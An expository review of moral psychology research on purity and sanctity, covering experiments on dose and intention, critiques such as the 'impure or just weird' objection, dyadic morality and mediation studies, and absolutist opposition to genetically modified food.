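Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested three hypotheses about how dose affects moral judgments. The domain-general hypothesis is that people use one system for all moral judgments, so dose should matter equally for harm and impurity. The trade-off hypothesis builds on earlier findings that people pay less attention to intention when they judge impure acts. If they look at outcomes instead, dose should matter more for impurity than for harm. The mere-trace hypothesis, which Rottman and Young favored, applies the logic of contamination to moral judgment and predicts that dose matters less for impurity than for harm.

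The researchers wrote pairs of offenses, one harmful and one impure, and used the same words to vary the dose of both. Some pairs varied frequency, such as a person starving a goat or having intercourse with a goat, either "once" or "frequently." Others varied magnitude, such as a person punching one person or 20, or inappropriately touching one corpse or 20. American adults rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first study, each participant saw only one version of each act. In the second, they saw both versions, separated by a short typing task.

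The third study used very small doses to test whether even a trace would matter. In one scenario, a person pushes a thumbtack a millimeter or a centimeter into a classmate's back, and in another, a person eats a slice of a neighbor's corpse that is a millimeter or a centimeter thick.

The table shows how much the average rating rose from the low dose to the high one. Cohen's *d* is that rise divided by the spread in the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

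| Study | Participants | Rise for harm | Rise for impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one version of each act | 177 | 14.6 points (*d* = 0.44) | 4.2 points (*d* = 0.14) |
| 2: both versions of each act | 81 | 12.0 points (*d* = 0.37) | 2.9 points (*d* = 0.09) |
| 3: very small doses | 168 | 9.4 points (*d* = 0.27) | 4.4 points (*d* = 0.12) |

Dose mattered less for impurity than for harm in all three studies, which is the opposite of what the trade-off hypothesis predicts. But the ratings for impurity still showed small, statistically reliable rises with dose, whereas a strict contamination rule predicts no rise. People did not simply add up harms either, since even large increases in dose raised the ratings for harm by less than 15 points on average. Rottman and Young accept that the two kinds of judgment may differ only in degree.

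Using the same words doesn't guarantee the same change in dose, either. Punching 20 people creates 20 victims, but touching 20 corpses may not create any. In the third study, a doctor prescribes medicine containing 0.001 percent or 0.1 percent mercury, and a scientist makes a monkey embryo's genome 0.001 percent or 0.1 percent more similar to a human's. The increase in mercury could turn a safe medicine into a poisonous one. Most people wouldn't know what the change in the embryo amounts to, and they might ignore it for that reason alone.

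The evidence would be stronger if dose mattered least for the most impure acts. That was true in the second study, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 16 acts. In the third, the correlation was only −0.12 and could easily have been due to chance. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these two sets of acts differ than that impurity itself causes the difference.

### When ignorance is an excuse

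The work on intention began when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich observed that in some cultures, people who break a purity rule by accident still count as impure and immoral. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, looked for the same pattern in 241 people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each read one story, written as though it had happened to them. In the harm stories, they poisoned someone or served a cousin a food the cousin was allergic to. In the incest stories, they slept with a sibling or parent, and in the eating stories, they consumed dog meat or urine. Half read that they had known what they were doing, and half that they hadn't. They then rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 7.

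| Act | Done knowingly | Done by accident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Taboo eating or drinking | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

Ignorance almost entirely excused the poisoner but did much less to excuse the person who slept with an unrecognized sibling. Sweetman and Newman (2020) successfully repeated one of the experiments in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*. FORRT's *When ignorance is no excuse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful repeat of four more by Gilad Feldman's group in 2021.

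Young and Saxe asked new participants about the agent's knowledge, control and intention, and about their own distress, to test whether earlier participants had refused to believe that anyone could commit incest unknowingly or had been so upset by it that they overlooked the excuse. The answers for accidental incest and accidental poisoning didn't differ significantly, but only about 20 people read each version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

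Failed attempts showed the reverse pattern. People who tried to harm someone and failed scored 6.00, nearly as high as those who succeeded, but people who slept with someone they wrongly believed to be their sibling scored only 4.20. The score rose to 5.65 when a fire alarm interrupted someone just before they slept with a real sibling. In both incest stories the person meant to commit incest and didn't, so participants seem to have judged how close the person came to actual incest.

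This fits the findings on dose better than it first appears to. People's judgments depend heavily on whether incest happened and much less on how often. A contamination rule would produce both results, although a strict one wouldn't make near misses seem worse than other failures.

The wording of the question also seems to matter. Most of the experiments asked how wrong "the action" was, and someone might call sex between siblings a wrong action while thinking that the siblings in the story did nothing blameworthy. When Young and Saxe instead asked about the decision to act, accidental incest scored 4.40 and accidental harm 3.16. That gap was a little over half the size of the one in the table and no longer statistically significant, though this experiment also had fewer people per story.

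### Evidence from brain scans and other societies

A brain region called the right temporoparietal junction becomes more active when people think about what others believe or intend. In a 2016 study, Alek Chakroff and colleagues scanned 23 people as they judged 24 harmful and 24 impure acts. The region was more active for the harmful acts, and its pattern of activity differed between intentional and accidental harms but not between intentional and accidental impurities. James Dungan and Liane Young largely replicated these findings in a 2019 scanning study of 29 people. The scans suggest that people think less about intention when they judge impurity, but they can't show why. If the stories describing the harmful and impure acts differ in some other way, the brain activity may reflect that difference.

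In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. In nine of the ten, people judged intentional harms such as theft to be worse than accidental ones. But in all ten, they judged deliberately breaking a food taboo to be no worse, or only slightly worse, than breaking it by accident.

People can be indifferent to intention when they judge harm as well as purity. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes how indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. Western law sometimes ignores intention too. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of drunk driving and selling alcohol to a minor, which can be crimes whether or not the offender meant any wrong. If people and courts also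 disregard intention when they judge dangerous acts, then disregarding it isn't enough to identify a sanctity judgment.

The best ethnographic case comes from Madagascar. According to Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. In their view, the punishment falls on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they also understand that the couple's intentions affect how much blame the couple deserves. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are considering both who is to blame and what incest does to the social order. Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, object that Astuti and Bloch never make clear which moral judgments they mean when they say that people disregard intention.

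That is a fair complaint about much of this research, because someone can be polluted without being guilty. Dungan and Young quote the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on breaking a taboo in Ghana: "You're polluted. You need to get clean." Even a blameless person may need to follow that instruction. Kupfer and colleagues make a similar point about disgust in their 2026 review. Anyone who sees a stabbing will feel horror, even if it was an accident, but what they think of the person holding the knife will depend on intent. Disgust at accidental incest could likewise persist without making the siblings any more blameworthy.

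### Impure, or just strange?

The most influential objection to these experiments concerns their stories. In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that researchers had compared ordinary, serious harms, such as poisoning a coworker, with bizarre and fairly minor impurities, such as washing out one's mouth with urine. If people judge strange or mild acts differently, that could explain the difference between the two sets of stories without any special role for purity. Gray and Keeney also found that ratings of harm and impurity correlated at about 0.87, so each accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in the other.

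The correlation between harm and impurity depends heavily on which acts the researchers choose. Rottman and Young looked for acts that were high on one and lower on the other. Across these acts, harm and impurity were almost unrelated in their second study (a correlation of 0.06) and moderately related in their third (0.45). Such acts exist, so people can tell harm and impurity apart. But if the two are highly correlated among more typical wrongs, people seldom need to distinguish them.

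Rottman and Young answered the point about severity by matching their harmful and impure acts for overall wrongness. They deliberately didn't match them for strangeness, because they considered seeming unnatural part of what makes an act impure. This reasonably describes how people use the word "impure", and the purity scale has an item about unnatural acts. But it makes their theory harder to test, since any effect of strangeness would count as an effect of purity.

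Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, compared the role of intention in purity and harm judgments again because they thought some of the original stories were flawed. In one, a person eats meat from the family's dead dog, which their partner had put in the freezer. Participants might condemn the partner's behavior even when the person eats the meat by mistake. In the new stories, the purity and harm versions differed only in the offense. For example, a man bakes his wife's birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass, and he either notices them and uses the flour anyway or never notices them.

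Among 237 Americans who judged 14 such situations on a scale from 0 to 6, intention changed ratings by 2.85 points for harmful acts and 2.33 for disgusting acts. The gap between these effects wasn't statistically significant, and Kupfer and colleagues concluded that intention matters equally for both.

Kupfer and colleagues' second study also poses a problem for Gray and Keeney. It compared mundane disgusting acts with bizarre ones like those in earlier research, such as drinking urine. Intention mattered about as much for the bizarre acts (2.66 points) as for the mundane ones (2.94). If strangeness had made people ignore intention in the original experiments, it should have done so here. The flaws in the original stories may therefore have been more specific, like the partner who froze the dog. Kupfer and colleagues also left out sexual offenses, so they didn't retest incest, the act that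 Young and Saxe studied most.

Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, suspected that 14 situations were too few, because judgments vary between situations as well as between people. In their simulations, a study with 14 situations had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. They wrote four new variants of each situation, making 70 in total, and gave them to 226 participants. In one situation, a man leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or farts, on purpose or by accident.

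This time, intention changed ratings by about 2.4 points for harm and 1.9 for impurity, and the difference of 0.49 points on the same scale was statistically reliable (*d* = 0.27). People still rated the impure acts as stranger, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result. Sweetman and McManus also found a significant difference when they reanalyzed Kupfer and colleagues' data with a model better suited to rating scales.

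Kupfer's figures also imply a difference of about half a point, so the two teams disagree more about how to describe the difference than about its size. In Young and Saxe's first experiment, the differences were 2.8 points for incest and 3.6 for taboo eating, so matching the stories seems to remove more than four fifths of the original effect. This comparison is rough because the acts were different too. Kupfer and colleagues report in their 2026 review that intention mattered equally for harm and disgust in other matched studies, including one in Iran, where people care a great deal about purity. But finding no significant difference doesn't rule one out, and a study could easily miss a difference of half a point.

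As Sweetman and McManus say, a difference this small could come from distinct systems for harm and purity, but it could also come from a single system that gives intention a little less weight in some cases. Nobody has yet tested the findings on dose in a comparable way. Rottman and Young used eight harmful and eight impure acts in each set, and their statistical model assumed that dose mattered equally for every act of the same kind, so a few unusual acts could have produced much of the difference they found.

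Dungan and Young offer another defense of a separate purity concern, arguing that purity rules protect oneself and harm rules protect other people. In their laboratory's research, participants tended to call an act impure when people did it to themselves and harmful when they did it to someone else, even if the act was cutting in both cases. Intention also mattered less for acts done to oneself. This would explain why the effect shrank when Kupfer and colleagues gave every disgusting act a victim. It doesn't explain their second study, in which intention mattered just as much for bizarre acts that people did to themselves.

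### What follows if amounts don't count

Dose matters for practical disputes because people often compromise by adjusting amounts. If a company cuts a chemical's residue by 99 percent, someone who worries that the chemical is harmful should worry less, but someone who thinks it defiles food may not be reassured at all, because some of it is still there. Similarly, under a strict contamination rule, making the monkey embryo in Rottman and Young's third study a hundred times less similar to a human would not weaken the objection to it.

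Benefits can still outweigh a wrong that stays the same size. If handling corpses scores 60 however many there are, and each life saved is worth 10, then saving seven lives justifies it. The number of lives stops mattering only if a person also refuses to put the wrong on the same scale as the lives, which psychologists study under the name "protected values." The contamination rule makes this refusal easier because, under it, a defilement either happened or didn't, and there is no obvious way to weigh that against five lives or five million. But Rottman and Young never offered their participants any benefit in return for an offense, so their experiments don't show that people reason this way.

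A contamination rule can also make people more permissive. If the first trace does all the damage, later ones add none, and Rottman and Young suggest that people may therefore feel free to pollute an ecosystem that is already slightly degraded. For example, someone who thinks only in terms of purity could strongly oppose dumping the first ton of waste in a lake but have no reason to object to the second.

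## A review of purity research: is sanctity a single moral concern?

The experiments on dose and intention compared impure acts with harmful ones. This comparison assumes that the impure acts belong together, but they included incest, drinking urine, handling corpses and altering a monkey embryo, and it isn't obvious what these have in common. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues examined what researchers mean by "purity." They found about nine different meanings and concluded that psychologists shouldn't use purity to explain moral judgment or political differences.

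Kurt Gray, who led the review, also defends dyadic morality, the theory that every moral judgment is based on perceived harm. Purity is the best-known apparent exception to that theory, so his team had a stake in the result. They published the full text of every definition they coded, so others can check their work.

### Nine meanings in 158 papers

The team searched a database of psychology research for peer-reviewed papers from 1990 to 2019 that used the word "purity." Most of the 1,033 papers they found were on subjects unrelated to morality, such as pharmacology or color perception. Of the rest, 158 defined moral purity, and 135 of those also measured it. The team left out 27 papers that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire without giving their own definition of purity.

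They coded whether each definition contrasted purity with harm, and which ideas it contained. They drew up the list of nine ideas themselves, from the history of the word and from the papers, and accept that someone else might merge some ideas or split others.

| What purity means | Papers | Share of the 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 137 | 87% |
| Avoiding germs and contamination | 129 | 82% |
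| Chastity and avoiding sexual taboos | 124 | 78% |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | 55% |
| Respecting God | 81 | 51% |
| Keeping the soul from defilement | 79 | 50% |
| Self-control | 40 | 25% |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | 23% |
| Not thinking immoral thoughts | 24 | 15% |

The average definition combined between three and four of these ideas, and only six papers used just one. In 116 papers, the definition and the measure didn't fully match. For example, researchers might define purity as a matter of the soul and then ask participants about contact with germs. Just over half of the papers mentioned the natural order, so a finding about "purity" may come from a study that had nothing to do with nature.

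Most concepts have several aspects, so the variety within purity would matter less if other moral concepts were just as varied. Gray and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by DiMaggio in which Americans rated how similar pairs of violations were. Pairs of purity violations averaged 2.27, compared with 2.76 for harm and 2.89 for loyalty. Purity violations also fit the definition of purity much less well than harmful acts fit the definition of harm. Purity seems to be the loosest of the three concepts, though its average similarity rating is only about half a point lower than harm's.

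### Is purity just "not harm"?

Gray and colleagues think purity is so varied because researchers define it by the absence of obvious harm between people. They compare house cats with all the animals that aren't house cats. House cats resemble each other, so a claim about them can be tested on typical cats, but the other animals include birds, worms and sponges, so there is no typical case to check. Likewise, if "impure" means "wrong, but without an obvious victim," a researcher whose theory fails for incest can try again with sacrilege or rotten meat and still call it a test of purity.

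The history of the field gives some support to this idea. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story of Julie and Mark to describe a harmless act, and used it to argue that morality extends beyond harm. The coding supports the idea less well. About 76 percent of definitions contrasted purity with harm, but only 16 percent did so explicitly. The other 60 percent counted as contrasts because the paper described purity alongside harm or built on earlier work that separated the two. Any paper that compares two foundations will describe both, without necessarily defining one as the absence of the other. Even the explicit cases often make a weaker claim. Calling an act wrong "even if no one is harmed" means that harm isn't necessary for wrongness, which leaves room for a positive account of what makes the act impure.

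### The verdicts on four claims

Gray and colleagues then assess four claims that researchers have made about purity, and find weaker evidence for the bolder ones. They readily accept that people use the language of purity in moral argument. Shweder's Indian participants did, and so did Donald Trump when he called impeachment a "dirty, filthy, disgusting word." However, in one analysis of American political advertisements, only 3 percent used the language of purity, while 45 percent used the language of harm. Speakers may also talk about filth for emphasis when they condemn something for another reason.

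Gray and colleagues consider the evidence that purity varies across cultures ambiguous, because it depends on which acts researchers ask about. The purity scale has items on chastity and God's approval, so religious conservatives score high. They suggest that a scale about yoga or juice cleanses would make purity look like a liberal concern. Many liberals also treat the environment as sacred and object to pollution for reasons beyond its harm to people. Perhaps nearly everyone has some idea of defilement, and groups differ in what they consider defiling.

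Gray and colleagues find little evidence that purity is a coherent construct, meaning one whose examples resemble each other and differ from examples of other things. Besides the objection that purity stories are stranger than harm stories, they argue that the measures mix purity with politics, religion and harm. People who score high on purity tend to disapprove of stem-cell research, for instance, but Scott Clifford and colleagues found that religion contributes to both the scores and the disapproval. In another study, participants rated the harmful acts as more impure than the acts that researchers had written to be impure, so many people may use "impure" to mean "wrong."

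The boldest claim is that purity has its own mental mechanism, which Haidt compares to a taste bud. All sour foods contain an acid, and taste buds for sourness respond to it. Gray and colleagues argue that nobody has found an equivalent feature that impure acts share. Disgust is the obvious candidate for the mechanism's output, but people find many things disgusting without finding them wrong, and experiments that induce disgust have had little effect on moral judgment. When researchers filmed people listening to accounts of purity violations, the listeners' faces showed anger more often than disgust. Gray's team also gave participants propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and it didn't directly soften their judgments of impure acts. It did soften them indirectly, through lower ratings of disgust, so disgust still seems to play some role.

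### How dyadic morality explains sanctity judgments

Dyadic morality offers another explanation of why people condemn these acts. On this theory, harm has three parts: an intentional agent, a vulnerable victim, and damage that the agent causes to the victim. People compare acts with a rough template of this pattern, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. If people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and she cried, they think he did something wrong, even though "gish" isn't a word, because the story fits the template.

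Nearly everyone condemns murder and child abuse because they match the template almost perfectly, but people disagree about masturbation and eating genetically modified food, which match it poorly. Under the theory, an immoral act must break a norm and arouse negative feelings as well as involve harm. Someone who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts other diners, but people see no victim, so they think the act is revolting rather than immoral.

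The theory can accommodate sanctity because it counts as harm whatever the person judging perceives as harm. The victim can be a soul, a family or a whole society. A Brahman who condemns a son for eating chicken after his father's death may believe that the meal keeps the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Opponents of gay marriage may believe that it weakens the family, that children will then fail to learn morality, and that society will eventually fall apart. Gray and colleagues call these indirect effects "higher-order harms." An outsider who doesn't share the belief sees no victim and concludes that the rule must be about something other than harm. In *Outraged* (2025), a book for general readers, Gray similarly traces political conflict to different beliefs about who is vulnerable to harm.

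Judging an act wrong also tends to make people see someone suffering from it, which makes the act seem worse still. In one study, participants who had read about a supposedly victimless offense, such as rubbing feces on a Bible, saw more suffering in a child's face. Gray's team takes this as evidence that people perceive harm automatically rather than inventing it later to win an argument.

But this two-way influence makes the theory harder to test, because Haidt's account also predicts that people who condemn an act will then report that it does harm. To decide between the theories, researchers need to know whether people perceived harm before they reached a verdict. Showing that people perceive harm quickly is not enough, since they could have reached the verdict even faster.

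### Three mediation studies

In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray used mediation analysis to try to find out which perception matters more. This method starts with the link between two measures, here disgust and moral condemnation. Researchers then add a third, perceived harm, and check how much the link shrinks. If it shrinks a lot, they say that harm "mediates" the link, meaning that disgust may lead to condemnation through perceived harm.

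In the first study, 169 Americans filled in a disgust questionnaire and gave their views on same-sex marriage. People who were more easily disgusted condemned it more, with a coefficient of 0.32 after adjustment for politics and age. Adjusting for perceived harm as well reduced the coefficient to 0.09, which was no longer statistically significant. The study measured perceived harm with a general scale, Belief in a Dangerous World, which includes items such as whether chaos and anarchy could break out any day. Someone can expect anarchy without believing that same-sex marriage will cause it, so the study is weak evidence about the harm people perceive in same-sex marriage.

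The second study measured perceived harm directly. Each of 145 Americans read one religious statement, such as "God does not exist" or "God is the creator of the universe," and rated their emotions and how harmful and immoral the statement was. Adding harm ratings to the model predicting immorality reduced the coefficient for disgust from 0.72 to 0.19. Adding anger reduced it nearly as much, to 0.26, so by the same reasoning disgust could lead to condemnation through anger.

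In the third study, 169 people rated 24 disgusting acts. Among the 16 that weren't plainly harmful, such as sex for money or finding a hair in one's food, the coefficient for disgust fell from 0.51 to 0.05 when the researchers controlled for both harm and weirdness. Harm accounted for 54 percent of the original link and weirdness for 35 percent.

Schein and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses aren't strict evidence of causation. But they argue that if people thought of harm only after reaching a verdict, adding harm to the analysis should leave the link between disgust and condemnation largely intact. This is wrong, as the correlations from their second study can illustrate. Condemnation correlated with disgust at 0.45 and with harm at 0.77. If disgust alone produced the verdict and people then rated harm to fit it, disgust and harm would correlate at 0.45 × 0.77, or about 0.35. A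 mediation analysis of these three correlations would attribute about 54 percent of the effect of disgust to harm, even though harm had no effect on the verdict.

Schein and colleagues reported a share of 72 percent for that study, with religion and the particular statement held constant. Haidt's order of events therefore comes fairly close to their result but doesn't fully reproduce it. Their check on the direction of influence doesn't help establish the order, because they swapped harm with disgust and never tested whether the verdict produces the ratings of harm. Asking people about everything in one sitting can't establish it either. Researchers would have to change what people believe about the victims of an act, or measure those beliefs well before asking for a verdict.

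### Do people think purity violations are immoral?

Several tests of purity come from outside Gray's team. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022) divided stories from earlier research into two kinds. Some involved a threat to physical health, such as eating a chocolate bar from a dustbin or stepping barefoot in vomit. Others did not, such as selling one's soul on a dare or writing "666" in a Bible. If purity is one moral concern, people should react similarly to both kinds.

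Kollareth and colleagues also changed the rating scale. Earlier studies often used a scale that started at "not immoral" and went up, so any stray answer made an act look slightly wrong. The new scale ran from 1 (extremely moral) to 7 (extremely immoral), with 4 as neutral. In three studies with a total of 1,784 Americans, health violations averaged between 4.0 and 4.5, neutral or barely on the immoral side. The other purity violations averaged between 4.9 and 5.4, and harm to other people averaged between 5.8 and 6.7.

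People's emotions also differed across types of purity violation. The researchers asked separately whether participants felt "disgusted" and "grossed out," to tell moral disapproval apart from physical revulsion. Health violations made people feel grossed out, but the other purity violations mostly didn't. Once the analysis included anger and disgust, feeling grossed out didn't predict how immoral people thought an act was, but feeling disgusted did. This supports the idea that Stanley's and Royzman's teams got different results for incest because they measured disgust differently.

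The results also raise doubts about the research on suicide, in which Rottman and colleagues treated a tainted soul as the sign of impurity. When Kollareth and colleagues asked people how much each act had tainted the person's soul, they gave the highest ratings to acts that harmed others. In the last two studies, ratings of taint and immorality were closely related, with coefficients of about 0.7. This supports the suspicion that people often use "taints the soul" to mean just "is very wrong."

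The stories were often mild, however. For the first study, the researchers excluded highly unusual acts and those, such as incest, that combine a health risk with another kind of offense. In the third study they looked for more serious violations, but their sexual stories were about things like watching pornography. Their findings therefore don't cast doubt on the condemnation of Julie and Mark, but they show that researchers can't assume people consider an act immoral just because it appears on a list of purity violations. The division between health and other violations also held up in the fourth study, where the difference in disgust remained large after the researchers adjusted for harm to others, intention and weirdness.

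### What one violation suggests about the next

Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, tested whether ordinary people group wrongs as Moral Foundations Theory does. They borrowed a method from research on categories. If people learn that robins have some hidden property, they are more likely to expect it in sparrows than in geese, because they think of robins and sparrows as closely related. Likewise, if people see two wrongs as the same kind, learning that someone has committed one should make them expect the other.

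The researchers wrote seven violations of each foundation, including liberty, which some versions of the theory add as a sixth. They chose acts that people had rated about equally wrong. They then told 372 Americans about one thing a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do another. For example, how likely is someone who cuts into a long line to drive past an injured man?

People estimated how likely someone who had committed one violation of a moral foundation was to commit another violation of the same foundation. Their average estimates were between 60 and 68 percent for care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty, but 36 percent for purity. They thought a purity violation was about as closely related to a violation of care (37 percent) or authority (38 percent) as to another purity violation.

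This is good evidence against a single concern, at least as ordinary people understand it. Purity violations such as viewing deviant pornography are also rare, and people may give any rare act a low probability. But in a later study that adjusted for how common the acts were, Landy and Bartels found that people's answers still fit the first study's grouping better than one based on Moral Foundations Theory. The theory predicts that purity will be grouped with loyalty and authority, the other binding foundations, but loyalty and authority were grouped with care and fairness, and purity was separate.

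That result is also awkward for Gray's view. If people saw impure acts as another kind of harm, they should expect someone who commits one to commit more obvious harms as well. Yet they thought violations of care were much more closely related to violations of fairness (52 percent) or authority (56 percent) than to impurity. The study can't settle the question, though, because it measured beliefs about which kinds of people commit which acts, and two acts could seem wrong for the same reason even if different people tend to commit them.

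### Which kind of disgust goes with purity?

According to the evolutionary account of sanctity, the foundation grew out of a system for avoiding disease. If so, people who react strongly to germs should care more about purity. *Disgust Sensitivity Relates to Moral Foundations Independent of Political Ideology* (van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues, 2017) combined eight samples totaling 2,478 people from the United States, Britain, India, Belgium, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere. All of them completed a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a scale that separately measures disgust at infection, at sex and at moral offenses such as deceiving a friend.

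The standardized coefficients in the table show how strongly each kind of disgust predicted each foundation score, controlling for political ideology, sex and the other two kinds of disgust.

| Foundation | Disgust at infection | Disgust at sex | Disgust at moral offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Fairness | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Authority | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
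| Purity | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Disgust at sex predicted purity scores far better than disgust at infection did, and disgust at infection had a slightly stronger link with authority than with purity. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the purity foundation grew mainly out of avoiding germs. However, the two kinds of disgust overlap, and disgust at infection correlated with purity at 0.31 before adjustment. The purity scale also includes an item on chastity, so part of its link with disgust at sex may come from measuring the same attitude twice.

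Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the link between purity scores and disgust barely changed when they took politics into account, falling from 0.36 to 0.32 for disgust at sex. This answers the criticism that the purity scale measures only political conservatism. The researchers didn't adjust for religion, which Gray and colleagues also suspect of inflating the scale's apparent power.

### The case for keeping sanctity

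Gray and colleagues concede that calling every wrong a "harm" is like calling every creature in a zoo an "animal." The label is accurate but hides how the creatures differ. Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory can take this point further. Suppose Brahmans condemn the son's meal because they think it harms his father's soul. To explain why they think so, we have to describe their beliefs about death and pollution, which the theory classes under sanctity. Treating the wrong as a harm turns a disagreement between a Brahman and an American about whether the meal is wrong into one about whether it is harmful, but doesn't explain why they disagree.

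Harm may be as loosely defined as purity, which Gray and colleagues complain has nine meanings that researchers can switch between to protect a theory. If harm includes damage to souls, institutions and the moral education of children, it is hard to imagine a condemned act for which nobody could name a victim. Dyadic morality would be better supported if its defenders could use people's earlier beliefs about victims to predict which acts they will condemn. Royzman and colleagues came close to doing this with incest, when students' doubts about whether the siblings' relationship would survive matched their verdicts.

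Defenders also argue that the purity scale is useful because it predicts attitudes, including those to stem-cell research. That is a good reason to keep using it, but weak evidence that it measures a single concern. A scale that combines religious belief, sexual conservatism and dislike of unnatural acts will predict any attitude that depends on one of the three. To explain the attitude, researchers need to find out which one it depends on.

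The small difference that Sweetman and McManus found in their 2026 research on intention gives little support to the idea of a separate mental system for sanctity, but it also doesn't establish that people condemn impure acts because they see harm in them.

### Purity rules as training in self-control

Gray and colleagues recommend that psychologists divide purity into narrower ideas and study each separately. Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard do something like this in *Moral disciplining* (2023), which builds a theory around self-control. They want to explain why so many societies condemn drinking, gluttony, lust, laziness and even some kinds of music and dance, when none of these directly hurts anyone else.

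Their explanation starts with cooperation. People need self-control to keep promises, stay faithful and do their share of the work, because these things mean giving up immediate pleasures for the sake of long-term relationships. Anything that seems to weaken self-control therefore looks like a threat to other people. Alcohol and immodest clothing may stir up impulses that lead to violence or adultery. Habitual overindulgence may leave people unable to resist later temptations to cheat. Fasting, prayer and modest living, by contrast, seem to train people to keep their obligations.

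John Harvey Kellogg, the American doctor who helped create breakfast cereal, held views of this kind in the 1880s. Gray and colleagues write that he thought lustful thoughts would ruin body, mind and soul, and that eating cornflakes every morning would help keep sexual urges away.

Like dyadic morality, this theory explains purity rules by their expected effects on other people. But it doesn't require anyone to see a victim in the act itself, since the danger lies in what an undisciplined person might do later. Because it doesn't rely on disgust, it can also explain more easily than disgust-based theories why people condemn pleasures that many of them find attractive, such as drinking and casual sex.

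The self-control account explains other purity violations less well. A family that eats its dead dog hasn't obviously given in to temptation, and someone who unknowingly sleeps with a sibling hasn't shown worse self-control than anyone else who has sex. The account also does little to explain objections to altering nature, since people who oppose genetically modified corn presumably don't think eating it makes anyone more likely to cheat or commit adultery.

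## Genetically modified food and gene editing

Opponents of genetically modified food often describe it in the language of sanctity. They call it "Frankenfood," object that it is unnatural, and warn that it contaminates the people who eat it and the land where it grows. Shweder's ethic of divinity included protecting nature from degradation. This dispute is a good test of whether objections to altering nature and objections to eating a dead pet share a concern.

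Genetic modification means altering an organism's DNA in a laboratory, for example by inserting a gene from another species. Gene editing uses newer techniques, such as CRISPR, to change DNA at a chosen point. Scientists can edit the genes of wheat, pigs or human embryos, so psychologists can ask whether people object to altering DNA in general or only to some uses.

### Absolutist opposition

American scientists and the American public disagree more about the safety of genetically modified food than about climate change or evolution. In a Pew survey published in 2015, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) doubted that people had reached their views by weighing risks and benefits,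 because most knew so little about the technology. In 2013, 54 percent of Americans told pollsters that they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. The researchers argued that such strong convictions make more sense if they come from a moral rule that forbids the practice whatever its effects.

To test this, they surveyed a sample of 859 adults that matched the American population in age, gender and income in the summer of 2013. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this." The second was that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks." The third was that allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and the fourth was that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

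People who opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the second statement counted as absolutist opponents. After the researchers excluded 56 people who contradicted themselves, 515 of the remaining 803 (64 percent) were opposed, and 366 of those 515 (71 percent) were absolutists. So nearly half of the 803 said they wanted a ban regardless of the benefits, which makes their opposition a protected value.

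The statement about amounts applies the contamination rule from the research on dose to a real policy. Eighty percent of participants answered it the same way as the statements about benefits and about other countries. People who reject the trade-off therefore usually also say that the amount does not matter, which Rottman and Young's experiments could not establish.

It is less clear how firmly people hold this view. Many packaged foods in the United States contain genetically modified corn or soybeans, so many absolutists probably eat them regularly, perhaps without knowing it. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues asked participants about absolutism either before or after showing them ten arguments for the technology, including that it could prevent blindness among the global poor. Absolutists made up 29 percent of those who saw the arguments first and 35 percent of those who saw them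 afterward. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with about 340 participants, the study could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points.

### Disgust or perceived risk?

Scott and colleagues then asked participants to imagine someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and to rate their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists were also angrier than supporters, but once the analysis included both emotions, only disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents. For fishing that kills dolphins, which 72 percent of people opposed absolutely, anger distinguished the absolutists and disgust did not, so disgust doesn't simply accompany every strong moral objection.

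Absolutists also scored higher on a general disgust sensitivity questionnaire, which asks about things unrelated to biotechnology. People may call modified food disgusting merely to express disapproval, but their reactions to unrelated unpleasant things are less likely to depend on their views about farming.

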